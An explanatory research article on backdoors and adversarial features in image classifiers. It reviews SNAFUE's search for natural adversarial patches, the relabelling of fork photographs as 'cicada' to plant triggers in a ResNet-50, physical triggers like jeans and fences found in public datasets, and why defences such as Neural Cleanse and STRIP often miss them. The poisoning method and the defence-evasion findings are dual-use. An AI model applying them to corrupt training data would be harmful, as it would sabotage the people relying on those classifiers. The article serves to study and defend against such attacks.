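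The patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles, which reminded the researchers of traffic lights, so they pasted a picture of a real traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had labelled the original photograph "bee" with 55% confidence and labelled the new one "fly" with 97% confidence. For most attacks the researchers tried at most ten natural patches, but they show only the six of 50 pictures in which the patch worked best. The experiment shows that such combinations exist but provides little evidence of how common they are.

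### SNAFUE

A person still had to look at the generated patches and think of a matching object. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated this step with a method called SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings". They applied it to ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as ResNet-50.

For the photocopier, the method first generates synthetic patches that make the network classify photocopiers as printers, and keeps the ten most effective. A term in the optimisation discourages patches that themselves resemble printers.

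It then compares these ten with a collection of ordinary pictures. The paper gives the size of the collection as 265,457, although the sources it lists add up to only 245,457. Half or more of the pictures come from ImageNet's validation set and a smaller dataset called TinyImageNet, and the others from collections of surfaces and everyday scenes. The network converts every picture, natural or synthetic, into its list of penultimate-layer features. The method measures the similarity of two lists $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

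$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Two pictures can score as a close match even if they look different to a person, because the score depends only on the network's features. A picture of a cat can therefore match a synthetic patch that shows no clear cat.

Some features vary widely among the ten synthetic patches and are probably incidental. To reduce their influence, the method multiplies feature $j$ of each synthetic patch by

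$$w_j=\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\Big),$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the ten patches. A feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 keeps 75% of its value, and one whose standard deviation exceeds its mean drops out. A second weight multiplies a patch's whole list by a measure of how well the patch worked. As described, this can do little except remove the weakest patch, because the cosine ignores the length of a list.

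The last step uses the 300 natural pictures most similar to any synthetic patch. The method excludes pictures for which the network ranks the target class among its top ten answers, which removes most pictures of printers. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into the 50 validation photographs of photocopiers and keeps the ten pictures that most increase the probability of "printer". This takes 15,000 pasted images, whereas trying the whole collection would take about 13 million for each pair of classes.

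### How often the patches work

Casper and colleagues define the success rate as the share of patched photographs that the network assigns to the target class, minus the share for the unpatched photographs. They first repeated the nine pasted-object attacks they knew of on ImageNet networks, three each from the activation atlases, the phrase descriptions and the generated patches. Using SNAFUE, they found successful natural patches for all nine, in most cases showing something similar to what the earlier researchers had used.

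They then took every ImageNet class as a source and paired it with the five classes that the network most often confused with it. This gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches. As a control, they cut patches from the centres of target-class photographs and screened them just as strictly. In a separate experiment, they paired ten kinds of clothing, such as "jersey" and "trenchcoat", with ten traffic-related targets, such as "fire engine" and "street sign". Mistaking clothing for a traffic-related object could matter for a car that has to detect pedestrians.

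| Patches | Number | Successful at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, all natural patches | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Similar classes, best natural patch for each pair | 5,000 | 19.3% |
| Similar classes, cut from target-class photographs | not given | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic, all natural patches | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The paper prints 19.5% for the second row, but its count of 963 out of 5,000 gives 19.3%.

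Even patches cut from photographs of the target class outweigh the rest of the image only 10.4% of the time, so the natural patches' 6.9%, about two thirds of that rate, is substantial. Both figures are for patches that had already passed the screening. The screening and the final measurement used the same photographs, because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, and this probably raises both rates.

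Some successful patches are less surprising than the cat. The classifier labelled hippopotamuses "Indian elephant" when the patch showed an African elephant, which has its own ImageNet class and which the filter had not removed. For "redbone" and "vizsla", two breeds of dog, the patches had brown fur, noses, blue backgrounds and grass in common, and Casper and colleagues couldn't tell which of these mattered. They do not report how many of the 3,451 successful patches are like these.

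A much easier test is whether any patch fools the network on at least one photograph. SNAFUE passed this test for all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs and for 87 of the 100 clothing and traffic pairs. But each pair involved ten patches and 50 photographs, so one success in 500 attempts was enough, and it could come from a photograph that was already hard for the network to classify.

### Why related classes are easier

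By the softmax formula, the difference between the logits of the source class $s$ and the target class $t$ is

$$f_s(x)-f_t(x)=\ln\frac{p_s(x)}{p_t(x)}.$$

Suppose a network assigns a photograph a probability of 70% for "photocopier" and 25% for "printer". The log probabilities differ by ln 2.8, or about 1. If it assigns another photograph 90% for "trenchcoat" and 0.001% for "fire engine", they differ by about 11.4. These numbers are invented, but small differences are to be expected for the similar pairs, because Casper and colleagues chose them from classes that the network confused with each other.

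Because the patch is small, the larger difference is even harder to overcome. SNAFUE pastes patches of 100 by 100 pixels into images of 256 by 256, so a patch covers about 15% of the image. The penultimate features of ResNet-18 are averages over positions in the image, so the patch supplies roughly 15% of each feature and the original photograph 85%. To change the first label, the patch alone would have to favour "printer" over "photocopier" by 0.85 × 1 / 0.15, or about 6 logit points. To change the second, it would have to favour "fire engine" over "trenchcoat" by about 65 points, which few natural pictures are likely to do, even pictures of fire engines.

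An earlier baseline fits this explanation. In their 2021 experiments, Casper and colleagues used photographs of randomly chosen target classes as patches covering a sixteenth of the image. The network gave the target class an average probability of only 0.0024. Natural objects may therefore have weak associations with distant classes that a small patch cannot bring out, and the result for clothing and traffic doesn't rule this out. A control with target-class patches would have helped to settle the question, but the 2022 paper reports none for the clothing experiment.

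Synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the clothing photographs, so an extreme enough patch can change the label even between dissimilar classes. Some target classes may also be easier to reach than others, since Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues report in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a small change to an image can produce the label "tennis ball" in a network nobody tampered with. In general, however, ordinary objects change labels between classes the network already separates poorly. A planted trigger with an arbitrary target class has to overcome a much larger difference.

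### Children on tricycles and cars that resemble crabs

Casper and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the errors they found. When they pasted young children into photographs of tandem bicycles, the network labeled the images "tricycle", presumably because it had learned to associate children with tricycles from its training photographs. Similarly, it labeled envelopes as cartons when cats were pasted onto them, presumably because cats like to sit in boxes.

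Red and orange cars caused the network to output "fiddler crab", and black-and-white birds caused it to output "killer whale". Cars and fiddler crabs rarely appear together. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network represents both with the same features, much as InceptionV1 does with baseball stitching and sharks' teeth. In their 2023 paper on planted triggers, they call errors that come from co-occurrence "dataset bias" and errors that come from shared features "misgeneralization". A red car can therefore be a trigger without being a spurious feature, since that term covers only objects that co-occur with the class.

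The distinction is useful, but Casper and colleagues assign the examples to the two types by plausibility. They did not count children in the tricycle photographs or cars in the crab photographs, though an object detector could have done so. The photocopier example is hard to assign. Cats might lie on printers at home more often than on photocopiers in offices, or the network might use similar features for cats and for something on a printer, and nobody seems to have checked either explanation.

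Mu and Andreas tested whether an error also occurs in other networks, but this only partly explains its cause. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that artificial patterns made to fool three ImageNet networks also worked on others, and concluded that the dataset is an important cause. But a dataset can lead many networks to confuse two things it never shows together. Once the rest of a red car has made "fiddler crab" very improbable, training hardly lowers the weight from "red" to that class. Similarly, a fork beside a whole pizza gains almost no weight. The network can therefore learn to tell red cars from red crabs by their surroundings and overall shape alone, which a pasted patch disrupts.

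The two types also differ in how easy they are to describe. Casper and colleagues used one program to caption each patch and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. The summaries correctly named cats and children. The summary for the red cars was "vehicles, mainly cars", which left out the colour, and ChatGPT found no common theme for a set of parallel lines that produced the label "spatula". A person who looked at the patches described them better.

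### From pasted patches to real photographs

Pasting a patch onto a photograph causes errors of its own, and some of them are most serious for similar classes. A patch may cover the part of a photocopier that distinguishes it from a printer. "Printer" was probably already the network's second-ranked label, so the label could change regardless of what the patch shows. Carter and colleagues used random noise to control for this. SNAFUE's success rate subtracts only the errors on unpatched photographs, and the paper reports no control with a neutral patch. The screening would favour cats over a blank square if cats added something, but how much of the 6.9% comes from covering the object is unknown.

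Patches are also rectangles with their own backgrounds, pasted at random positions and often at the wrong scale. A cat in a real photograph would sit on the photocopier, cast a shadow and perhaps hide the controls. The closest physical test used synthetic patches. In 2021 Casper and colleagues printed the ten strongest of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The average probability of the target class was 0.312, more than half the patches' effect in digital images. These effects can therefore survive changes of camera, lighting and angle, but printed patches selected for their strength are very different from a real cat.

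Image generators can combine objects without pasting. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) studied CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. The researchers looked for phrases linked to the units that favour one class over another, and found, for example, that "elephant" pushes CLIP from "cat" towards "dog". A language model then described scenes containing both a cat and a cue such as an elephant, and an image generator drew them. The scenes have no pasted edges, and nothing covers the cat. However, the generator draws each scene from scratch, so there is no matching picture without the elephant, and the cat may look more like a dog.

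Pasted-object tests are therefore better at showing that a network is sensitive to a combination than at predicting how often it will fail in use. To estimate that, researchers would have to take or collect photographs of cats on photocopiers and compare the network's errors on them with its errors on photographs of the same machines without cats. No one appears to have done this for the combinations SNAFUE found, or to have published a similarly broad search on vision models from 2025 or 2026.

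## Fork images relabelled as cicadas to plant a trigger

Pasting ordinary objects into photographs almost never changed the label to an unrelated class, but false labels in the training data can give an object this effect. In a 2023 experiment, Casper and colleagues picked the class "cicada" at random and gave that label to ImageNet photographs that contain a fork, without editing the images. They then continued training a network on the altered dataset. Afterwards the network labelled about three in ten fork photographs "cicada".

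### From a detector to a trained network

Casper and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 and used a pretrained detector to find photographs containing the chosen object. The detector scores each object it finds, and they set the score thresholds so that about 1 in 1,500 training images passed for each object, or roughly 854 of ImageNet's 1,281,167. All the objects they chose are COCO categories, so the detector was probably trained on COCO.

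They gave the selected images the target label and fine-tuned the network, continuing training from its existing weights for two epochs (passes through the dataset). The technique is similar to the one in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*.

The update rule explains why the fork becomes the trigger even though each relabelled photograph also shows other things. When the network first trains on a photograph of carbonara with a fork, relabelled "cicada", it gives "cicada" a probability near zero. The error is therefore large, and training increases the weights to "cicada" from everything in the picture, including the pasta. But most photographs of pasta contain no fork and keep their correct labels. Whenever the network gives "cicada" some probability on one of these, training lowers the weight from pasta to "cicada" again. The fork's weight is lowered this way only when the network trains on a fork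 photograph that kept its correct label.

The paper describes 12 backdoors in one ResNet-50, four of them triggered by natural features. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which invited people to search for the triggers, disclosed that the same network contains four more. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* confirms that these were also natural-feature backdoors, which Casper and colleagues had kept secret. The network therefore has 16 backdoors, eight of them with natural-feature triggers.

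The full fine-tuning procedure lowered the network's accuracy on clean validation data by 2.9 percentage points. The fork's share of this loss is unknown. If the secret triggers used as many images as the others, the false labels cover about 0.8% of the training set. The triggers can directly explain only a little of the loss. At the detection threshold used in training, about 270 of the 50,000 validation photographs would contain one of the eight objects. If the network gives the target label to a third of those, accuracy falls by about 0.2 points. The rest could come from side effects of the false labels or from the additional training itself. Fine-tuning a second network for two epochs on the original labels would show how much the additional training contributes. Someone who knew the network's earlier accuracy might notice the drop, but someone who received only the finished network would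 have no earlier figure to compare.

### Success rates for eight objects

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, give the results for all eight objects.

| Trigger | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | Spoonbill | 42.8% |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% |
| Apple | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% |
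| Fork | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% |

The average is 33%. An untampered network would hardly ever label a chair "coho salmon", so even 17.6% is a large effect. For comparison, the networks without a backdoor in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* gave the target label to 0% of the images with a trigger.

It is less clear what the rates measure. The caption in the 2023 paper describes the success rate as the effectiveness of the backdoors "when inserted into validation-set data", which fits a sticker that a program pastes into a photograph, but the forks were already in the photographs. The method section doesn't give a separate definition for natural features. Most likely, Casper and colleagues ran the detector on the validation photographs and counted how often the network classified those with forks as "cicada".

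At the training threshold, the detector would find only about 33 fork photographs in the validation set. With so few images, a success rate near 31% has a standard error of about 8 points, and most of the differences in the table would be too small to interpret. However, the donut sample was probably larger, because a rate that rounds to 42.8% requires at least 138 photographs, with 59 successes, unless the figure is an average of probabilities. The researchers may have used a lower threshold or additional photographs for donuts. A lower threshold would reduce the success rate, because it would admit small or indistinct donuts like those that kept their correct labels in training.

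In a preprint of the paper, Casper and colleagues report that all but one of the natural-feature triggers fooled the network on at least 40% of images, and that accuracy fell by less than 2 points. But in the published version, only the donut reaches 40% among the four triggers listed. They may have trained a new network or changed the measurement between the two versions.

The success rate also doesn't separate the fork's effect from that of the objects around it. Photographs with forks often show plates and tablecloths, so the relabelled images linked these to "cicada" too. The many fork-free table settings that kept their labels should have weakened that link, but the success rate doesn't show by how much. Researchers could measure the fork's own effect by comparing photographs of the same table with and without the fork.

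### The invented example after relabelling

The hypothetical dataset from the first section has 1.3 million images, of which 3,874 contain a fork. Relabelling 1 in 1,500 images changes 867 labels to "cicada". If the 867 images are chosen at random from the fork photographs, the labels on fork photographs change as follows.

| Label | Fork images before | Fork images after |
|---|---|---|
| Cicada | 1 (0.03%) | 868 (22%) |
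| Each of the 20 food classes | 130 (3.4%) | 101 (2.6%) |
| All food classes together | 2,600 (67%) | 2,018 (52%) |
| All remaining classes together | 1,273 (33%) | 988 (26%) |

More than half of the fork photographs still have a food label, but those labels are spread over 20 classes, and the network has to output a single class. If it could detect only the fork, training would push it towards a probability of 22% for "cicada" and 2.6% for each food. It would then output "cicada", with a logit about 2.2 higher than that of any one food.

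The same fork does not make the network answer "cicada" when it is next to a plate of pasta that the network recognises. Of the 130 carbonara photographs with a fork, about 29 are relabelled "cicada" and 101 keep the label "carbonara". A network that recognises both objects and matches these proportions gives "carbonara" 78% and "cicada" 22%, so it answers "carbonara" every time. For "cicada" to come first, the researchers would have had to relabel more than half of the fork photographs, or about 1 in 670 of all images.

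In this example, the success rate could range from 0% to 100%, depending on how many test photographs show a recognisable dish. The example illustrates how the fork competes with the rest of the picture. It wasn't fitted to the data, so its 22% resembles the measured success rates only by coincidence. The real number of forks in ImageNet is unknown. The actual selection wasn't random either, because the detector picked the photographs with the highest scores. These probably showed the clearest forks, while photographs with small or half-hidden forks kept their original labels. A network trained on such data could learn to label a picture "cicada" when the fork is prominent, even beside a plate of pasta.

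### Patches and styles in the same network

The other eight backdoors in the network involved editing the images. For four of them, Casper and colleagues pasted a patch of 64 by 64 pixels at a random position in training photographs of 224 by 224, covering about 8% of the area. They varied the patch's colours and added noise. They also blurred its edges, because the network might otherwise have learned to respond to any sharp border. For the other four they used style transfer, which redraws a whole photograph with the textures and colours of another picture.

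Half of these triggers work on any photograph, and the other half work only on photographs of one source class. A green star, for example, should make the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but not affect how it classifies other objects. For each relabelled wallet, the researchers also added the star to one photograph of another class and kept its correct label, to teach the network this restriction.

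| Trigger | Type | Source class | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0% |
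| Wood grain | Style | Ladle | Capuchin | 82.0% |

These rates are easier to interpret because the researchers could add the trigger to any test photograph. The four rates for triggers with a single source class are all multiples of 2%, as expected from tests on the 50 validation photographs of that class.

The weakest edited trigger succeeds almost twice as often as the strongest natural feature, even though the patches and styles each used half as many poisoned images as the natural features, about 1 in 3,000 training images. A shortage of poisoned images therefore can't explain the gap by itself.

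How the labels were distributed probably explains part of it. Every training image with the smiley patch was labelled "bullfrog", so training pushed the probability of "bullfrog" on such images towards 1. Some photographs with forks were labelled "cicada", while others had the correct label.

The green star had a success rate of 98.0% even though half of the photographs with a star kept their correct labels. This is not a counterexample, because the object in the photograph determined the label, and only wallets with a star were relabelled "orangutan". No such rule separated the relabelled fork photographs from the others, except perhaps that the relabelled forks were easier to see.

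### Why the natural features work less often

Casper and colleagues did not test why the natural features had lower success rates. The explanations below are hypotheses, and only one has experimental support, from a different setting.

A fork usually appears next to something that the network recognises well, as in the invented example, and that object can outweigh the fork in determining the label. However, the researchers also pasted patches into photographs whose main object was in plain view, and these changed the label more than nine times in ten. The other object can therefore outweigh the fork only because the fork's link to "cicada" is comparatively weak.

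Small or varied objects may make weaker triggers than a patch, which always has the same size and nearly the same appearance. A fork may be a few pixels wide, lie at any angle or be partly hidden by a hand. A fork that covers 1% of the picture also contributes much less to the averaged penultimate features than a patch that covers 8%. The success rates only partly fit this explanation. Chairs come in many shapes and have the lowest rate, while donuts look much alike and have the highest, but potted plants also vary a great deal and come second. Varied objects can also be effective triggers under other conditions. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* reports that, on average, 68% of images containing the trigger received the target label when the triggers were wheels, jeans and chairs.

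*Too few images may have been relabelled.* In those other conditions, a fifth of the training images were poisoned, 300 times the share that Casper and colleagues used for each natural feature. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* varied this share with jeans as the trigger, and the success rate rose with it. This is direct evidence that the amount of poisoned data matters, but it doesn't show how much more the fork would need, because those networks had about ten classes and trained for 50 epochs.

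If the detector mistakes a whisk for a fork, the whisk photograph gets the label "cicada" and weakens the link between forks and that class. If the researchers used the same detector to choose test photographs, its mistakes would also count as failures of the trigger. For this second effect alone to reduce a perfect trigger's success rate to 30.8%, more than two thirds of the supposed fork photographs would have to contain no fork. That seems unlikely with a threshold strict enough to select 1 image in 1,500, though a detector may do worse on ImageNet than on its training data.

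Casper and colleagues relabelled about the same number of images for every object, so common objects should have had more photographs left with correct labels. Chairs appear in many indoor scenes, so these correctly labelled photographs could explain their low rate. This can't happen in the same way in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, where the correctly labelled training images of the affected classes were chosen because they didn't contain the trigger. The two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether this explanation is right.

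Several of these explanations predict the same result for chairs, and eight objects are too few to tell them apart. It would help to sort the test photographs by the size of the trigger object and by how clearly the main object is visible. To test the effect of the correctly labelled forks, researchers could remove them from the training set and repeat the fine-tuning.

### Apples, spoons and flowerpots

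Casper and colleagues write that they kept the set of triggers "disjoint with ImageNet classes", and no trigger shares its name with an ImageNet class. COCO also includes bananas, oranges, broccoli, hot dogs and pizza, which are ImageNet classes, but none of them is a trigger.

Several of the trigger objects match or resemble an existing ImageNet class. ImageNet has classes for Granny Smith apples, wooden spoons, flowerpots, barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs. It also has classes for cheeseburgers, which are arguably sandwiches, and bagels, which look much like donuts. Casper and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2024 competition accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct names for two of the secret triggers. Forks and carrots are the best examples of objects without a class of their own, although ladles and spatulas, which have classes, resemble forks in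 some ways.

The overlap matters because a class such as "Granny Smith" can have up to 1,300 training photographs, more than the roughly 854 that the researchers relabelled for apples. If the detector selected many of these, the experiment partly relabelled one class as another. The network would then learn to answer "bucket" for the main object of a photograph, which is easier than responding to an apple in the background. If most of the Granny Smith photographs kept their labels, the network also learned during the same fine-tuning to associate apples with "Granny Smith", which would weaken the trigger.

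The paper doesn't report how many relabelled photographs came from such classes, and the success rates show no clear pattern. Apples and potted plants are above the average, while spoons and chairs have the two lowest rates. A breakdown of the relabelled images by original class would show which triggers were objects without a label.

### How far the comparison with food holds

Casper and colleagues compare the fork-to-cicada link to the one that any ImageNet network would learn between forks and food. The learning process is the same because the update rule treats true and false labels alike. In both cases, the rest of the picture also affects the label. The network therefore labels fewer than a third of natural fork images as cicadas, so the paper's statement that it learns to do this for "any image that naturally contains a fork" is too strong.

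The false labels change how much the network learns from each photograph. With the correct label, a fork beside a full plate of pasta gains almost no weight, because the pasta already predicts the label. After relabelling, the pasta leads the network to the wrong answer, so the error is large however clearly the food is visible. The fork is one of the few things in the picture that can reduce that error consistently over the whole training set. A planted link between forks and cicadas should therefore gain more weight from each photograph than an accidental link between forks and food. The planted link also makes the network less accurate on ordinary photographs with forks, while the accidental one may help.

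Another difference is that the planted link favours one class, while the link to food is spread over many dishes. In the invented example, forks still appear with food labels more than twice as often as with "cicada", yet the network labels a fork alone "cicada". Cicadas otherwise have nothing to do with tables or meals, so this error is obvious to anyone who sees it, but if a network labels a fork on an empty plate "carbonara", a person could attribute that to ordinary confusion.

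Casper and colleagues suggest that natural-feature backdoors may be the most realistic of their three types. This is reasonable for the triggers' appearance but less so for the labels, since hundreds of fork photographs are unlikely to be labelled "cicada" by accident. They also warn that planted links tend to be strong, which may make them easier to find than the errors of an untampered network. The warning applies most clearly to the patch and style triggers, as the link from chairs to salmon is weaker.

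The experiment measured the planted link between forks and "cicada" but not the accidental link between forks and food, so their relative strength is unknown. Researchers could compare them by using photographs of forks on bare tables to measure how much the fork raises the food logits in the original network and how much it raises the "cicada" logit after fine-tuning.

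## Jeans, fences and doormats as triggers found in public datasets

A *physical backdoor* responds to a real object in front of the camera, so nobody has to edit an image to activate it. The fork backdoor is one example, and Casper and colleagues could plant it with photographs already in ImageNet. For the earlier paper *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took their own photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects: sunglasses, a bandana, clip-on earrings, white tape, coloured dot stickers and two temporary face tattoos. Of their 3,205 photographs, 2,670 show one of the objects.

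They used these to train networks that name the person in a photograph. For each backdoor, a quarter of the training photographs showed the trigger and were labelled with the name of one chosen volunteer, the target, whoever was in the picture. VGG16, a common network, gave the target's name for 100% of test photographs with sunglasses and 98% of those with a bandana, while its accuracy on photographs without a trigger stayed at about 100%. A network without a backdoor gave the target's name for 10% of the test photographs, presumably because the target was in about a tenth of them.

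Earrings worked as triggers only 69% of the time. They are about as small as the tattoos, which worked well, so size doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the success rate rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses off the face, it fell to 81%. A face recognition network relies mostly on the middle of the face, so objects elsewhere influence it less. Ordinary photographs don't have a fixed layout as faces do, so this result may not carry over to forks.

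The face dataset covers only ten people, yet it took months to collect. A group with many of the same members then looked for images that were easier to collect.

### Objects that appear beside many classes

In 2022, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (the published version of *Natural Backdoor Datasets*) that public datasets already contain many photographs in which a possible trigger appears next to other objects. Jeans, for example, appear in photographs of guitars, motorcycles and horses. Someone can create a dataset for a physical backdoor without taking any pictures by giving all of these photographs the same false label and leaving photographs of the same objects without jeans unchanged.

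To find such objects, the researchers turned a dataset into a graph, a network in which each point (node) is a kind of object and each line (edge) connects two objects that appear in the same photographs. An edge's weight is the number of photographs the two objects share. In the paper's diagram of the OpenImages collection, jeans share between 81 and 268 photographs with each of five other objects: scarves, skateboards, guitars, high heels and motorcycles.

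A good trigger has edges to many other objects and shares many photographs with each of them. The simplest measure of this adds up the weights of an object's edges:

$$c_i=\sum_k A_{ik},$$

where $A_{ik}$ is the number of photographs that objects $i$ and $k$ share. Suppose one object shares 300 photographs with guitars and none with anything else, while another shares 50 with each of six classes. Both score 300, but only the second object can affect six classes. Counting edges without their weights gives 1 and 6. Wenger and colleagues also used more elaborate measures of how central an object is. One of them, betweenness, counts how often an object lies on the shortest path between two others. Jeans do well on it because they connect objects that seldom share a photograph, such as guitars and horses. The different measures mostly picked the same candidates.

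Varied neighbouring objects also help the network learn the right trigger. If all the relabelled photographs showed guitars, the network could link the target class to some kind of guitar picture. When some show motorcycles or horses instead, the jeans are one of the few things the photographs have in common.

The affected classes should rarely appear together. If "motorcycle" and "helmet" were both affected, a photograph of a rider would contain both classes but have only one label, which would make ordinary training harder. Many relabelled photographs of jeans and motorcycles would also contain helmets, so the network could link helmets to the target class. Wenger and colleagues therefore looked for a large group of the trigger's neighbours with no edges between them, called an *independent set*. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, so they used an approximate method.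 They also ignored edges that represent only a few photographs.

Using betweenness, the researchers found wheels, jeans and chairs as triggers in OpenImages, and jeans, chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet. The fences appear with tigers, wallabies and toucans, probably because many of these photographs come from zoos. The doormats appear with loafers and several breeds of dog. The researchers dropped candidates such as "man" and "human eye" because people often appear in photographs by accident and could activate the backdoor. They kept jeans and chairs, although the same objection applies to both.

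The ImageNet graph is less reliable than the OpenImages one, because people checked the OpenImages labels. On the 20 ImageNet photographs the researchers labelled by hand, the machine-made labels included 14 wrong objects and missed 16. This method gives an ImageNet photograph 2.9 labels on average, so about a quarter of the labels were wrong if the 20 images were typical. The candidate triggers on ImageNet also include "website", which is not really an object in a scene.

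### Results on OpenImages and ImageNet

The main experiments used networks with about ten classes. Relabelled photographs made up 20% of the training data. The table gives clean accuracy and trigger accuracy, the paper's term for the success rate on photographs that already contain the trigger. The OpenImages figures are averages over wheels, jeans and chairs.

| Network | OpenImages, clean | OpenImages, trigger | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, trigger |
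|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Backdoor, affected classes rarely co-occur | 72% | 68% | 70% | 58% |
| Backdoor, without this condition | 58% | 63% | 59% | 71% |

The backdoors work, but they are easier to notice than the fork backdoor. They lower clean accuracy by 7 points on OpenImages and 11 on ImageNet. Wenger and colleagues call this loss small, but it is large enough for anyone who knew the expected accuracy to suspect a problem.

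Choosing classes that rarely co-occur raises clean accuracy by 14 points on OpenImages and 11 on ImageNet. The effect on the trigger is less clear, because trigger accuracy is 5 points higher with these classes on OpenImages but 13 points lower on ImageNet, with a reported spread of up to 10 points around some of the averages. The researchers expected overlapping classes to reduce both kinds of accuracy, but their results support this only for clean accuracy.

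The higher figure for jeans (68%, against 30.8% for the fork) doesn't show that jeans are a better trigger, because the two experiments differ greatly in the number of classes, the share of relabelled images and the number of trigger photographs that kept their correct labels. Both experiments also started from networks trained on ImageNet, which has a class for jeans but none for forks, so the networks had probably already learned the features needed to recognise jeans.

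A small experiment suggests that triggers become less effective as the number of classes grows. With jeans as the trigger on OpenImages, trigger accuracy was 68% after adding five correctly labelled classes and 63% after adding ten. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 64% and 58%. The decline may not be due to the number of classes itself, because the additional images may have diluted the poisoned ones and the researchers did not adjust the training settings for the larger datasets.

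Wenger and colleagues compare their results with an earlier test on everyday objects, in which the trigger was a yellow smiley sticker. They report 89% clean accuracy and 84% trigger accuracy for that test when 20% of the data was poisoned. The test's own 2020 paper reports more than 90% for both once the poisoned share reached 10%. In both reports the sticker worked better than wheels, jeans and chairs, but its dataset was also more uniform, because its creators had photographed simple household objects themselves.

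### Defences designed for digital patterns

Most defences against backdoors come from work on triggers edited into an image. In the face study, Wenger and colleagues tested four of these defences on six of the seven objects, leaving out earrings. The later study repeated the tests on the six datasets with wheels, jeans, chairs, fences and doormats.

Neural Cleanse examines a trained network for a label that it will assign to any image after an unusually small change, while the other three methods look for individual images.

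*Activation clustering* groups training images that produce similar internal responses in the network, on the assumption that images with a trigger activate different units from other images with the same label.

*Spectral signatures* looks for outliers among training images with the same label. It finds the direction $v$ along which their features vary most, much as PCA did for the hummingbird photographs, and gives each image $x$ the score

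$$s(x)=\big\langle \phi(x)-\bar\phi,\;v\big\rangle^2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the image's list of features and $\bar\phi$ is the average for that label. The images with the highest scores are the most suspicious.

*STRIP* checks each image submitted to the trained network. It blends the image with several ordinary ones and measures how much the network's predictions vary. A photograph of a dog soon stops looking like a dog when blended, so the predictions change, but a bright digital pattern stays visible and the network keeps predicting the target label.

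| Defence | What the figure counts | Face study, range over six objects | Public datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Networks flagged | 0–60% | 16% |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned training images found | 41–54% | 9.7% |
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned training images found | 41–45% | 65.0% |
| STRIP | Images with the trigger found | 11–41% | 4.0% |

For the public datasets, the Neural Cleanse figure counts only networks in which it flagged the correct target label.

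The figures for activation clustering and spectral signatures are hard to interpret without the number of ordinary images each method wrongly flagged. In the face study, activation clustering wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of ordinary images, so it was no better than chance. For STRIP, the researchers set the false alarm rate in the face study to 5%. If they kept this setting for the public datasets, STRIP's 4.0% there is no better than random flagging.

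The spectral signatures method found 65.0% of the poisoned images in the public datasets, but removing the images it flagged and retraining the network lowered trigger accuracy by only 4% on average. This is possible because enough poisoned images can remain after the removal. If 20% of the images are poisoned and a method removes 65% of those, at least 8% of the remaining images are still poisoned, about 120 times the share that was enough for the fork backdoor to work in three out of ten photographs.

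In the face study, Wenger and colleagues attribute the defenses' failures to the objects themselves. Sunglasses and bandanas activate many of the same units as ordinary faces, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86, so activation clustering has little difference to detect. Everyday objects also fade when STRIP blends the photograph with another. Both explanations are plausible and would also apply to jeans.

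The large share of poisoned images may also have made detection harder. If the target is one of ten equally large classes, its own photographs make up 8% of the training data and the relabelled ones 20%, so more than two thirds of the images with the target label are mislabelled. A method that looks for a few unusual images within a label might flag the correctly labelled ones instead. These tests therefore don't show how well the methods would work against a few hundred relabelled forks. The project's website, *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, states that physical backdoors resist "all" defences aimed at digital triggers, while the published paper says "most".

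### What the heat maps show about the triggers

The 2022 study also tested part of a fifth defence, SentiNet, which uses heat maps to find the region of an image responsible for the network's answer. For each of the six datasets, the researchers made 75 heat maps, using 25 photographs and three networks. Two researchers checked the maps, and a map passed if either of them saw any part of the trigger object in the highlighted region. On average, 56.9% of the heat maps passed.

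This is a best case, because the researchers identified the images that contained a trigger for SentiNet and gave it the target class. SentiNet normally has to infer both. It also assumes that triggers are small, but a chain-link fence can fill the whole picture. Wenger and colleagues still see this approach as the most promising of the five.

The heat maps are also evidence about what the networks had learned, and here the results differ a great deal between objects.

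| Dataset | Trigger | Heat maps that include part of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | Chair | 82.6% |
| ImageNet | Doormat | 74.6% |
| ImageNet | Chain-link fence | 57.3% |
| ImageNet | Jeans | 57.3% |
| OpenImages | Jeans | 41.3% |
| OpenImages | Wheel | 28.0% |

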